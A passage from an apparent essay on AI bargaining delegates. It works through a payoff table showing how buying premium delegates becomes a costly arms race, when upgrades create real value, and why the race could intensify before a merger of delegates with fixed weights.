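Suppose Ana and Ben have £100 of savings to divide, and a premium delegate costs £20 more than a basic one. Two equal delegates agree on an even split, but a premium delegate gets £75 against a basic one:

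| | Ben has a basic delegate | Ben has a premium delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has a basic delegate | Ana £50, Ben £50 | Ana £25, Ben £55 |
| Ana has a premium delegate | Ana £55, Ben £25 | Ana £30, Ben £30 |

Ana is £5 better off with the premium delegate whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore buy one and end up with £30 instead of £50. This resembles the race for better interview suits. These delegates are positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense, because a delegate's value to Ana depends on how it compares with Ben's, though not in Hirsch's, because companies can copy software cheaply. Computing power is harder to copy, so richer people may stay ahead even if everyone can use the same model.

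Better delegates can also create value. If two premium delegates found £150 of savings instead of £100, Ana and Ben would each have £55 after paying for the delegates, so the upgrade would be worthwhile for both. How wasteful the race is depends on how much of a delegate's extra ability goes into finding better deals and how much into getting a larger share of them.

A merger would end this race, but the race could become much more intense just before the merger. A weak delegate in the merger talks may accept a low weight that lasts as long as the merged agent does, whereas in an ordinary negotiation it would lose only one deal. For example, if Ana's better delegate wins her a weight of 0.6, she may get more than two thirds of everything the agent divides between them. Ben can avoid this if, before bargaining over the weights, both sides agree to use the same model with the same computing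 power. Ana has less reason to agree if she has already paid for a better model.
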